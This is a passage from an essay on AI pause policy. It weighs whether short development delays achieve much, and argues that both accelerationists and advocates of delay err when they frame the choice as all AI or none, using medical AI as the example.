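These waits would lead to so few extra deaths that it would be very hard to call them deathist, but they may also achieve very little. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hoped for. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. A two-week wait could still be worthwhile if testers used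 it to find a dangerous fault and the company was then willing to wait longer.

### All AI or none

Doctors could go on using today's screening software during a pause in training larger models. If a woman dies of a tumour the software could have found, because her hospital never bought it, the pause isn't to blame. An accelerationist who counts her as a victim of the pause makes the common error of treating the choice as one between all AI and none. But the count should include a patient who dies because nobody built the superintelligence that would have cured her.

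Advocates of delay make the reverse error when they say narrow AI will provide the cures anyway. A tool that finds tumours earlier doesn't show that a similar tool could reverse ageing, and patients who need their ageing reversed may get nothing from exempting narrow AI.

Some proposals would also restrict more AI than their supporters suggest. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. Medical AI runs on similar chips and often uses the same algorithms, so a ban that broad could slow the narrow medical work they want to speed up. Anyone who answers the charge of deathism by pointing to medical AI needs to say which chips and research would still be allowed for medical use.
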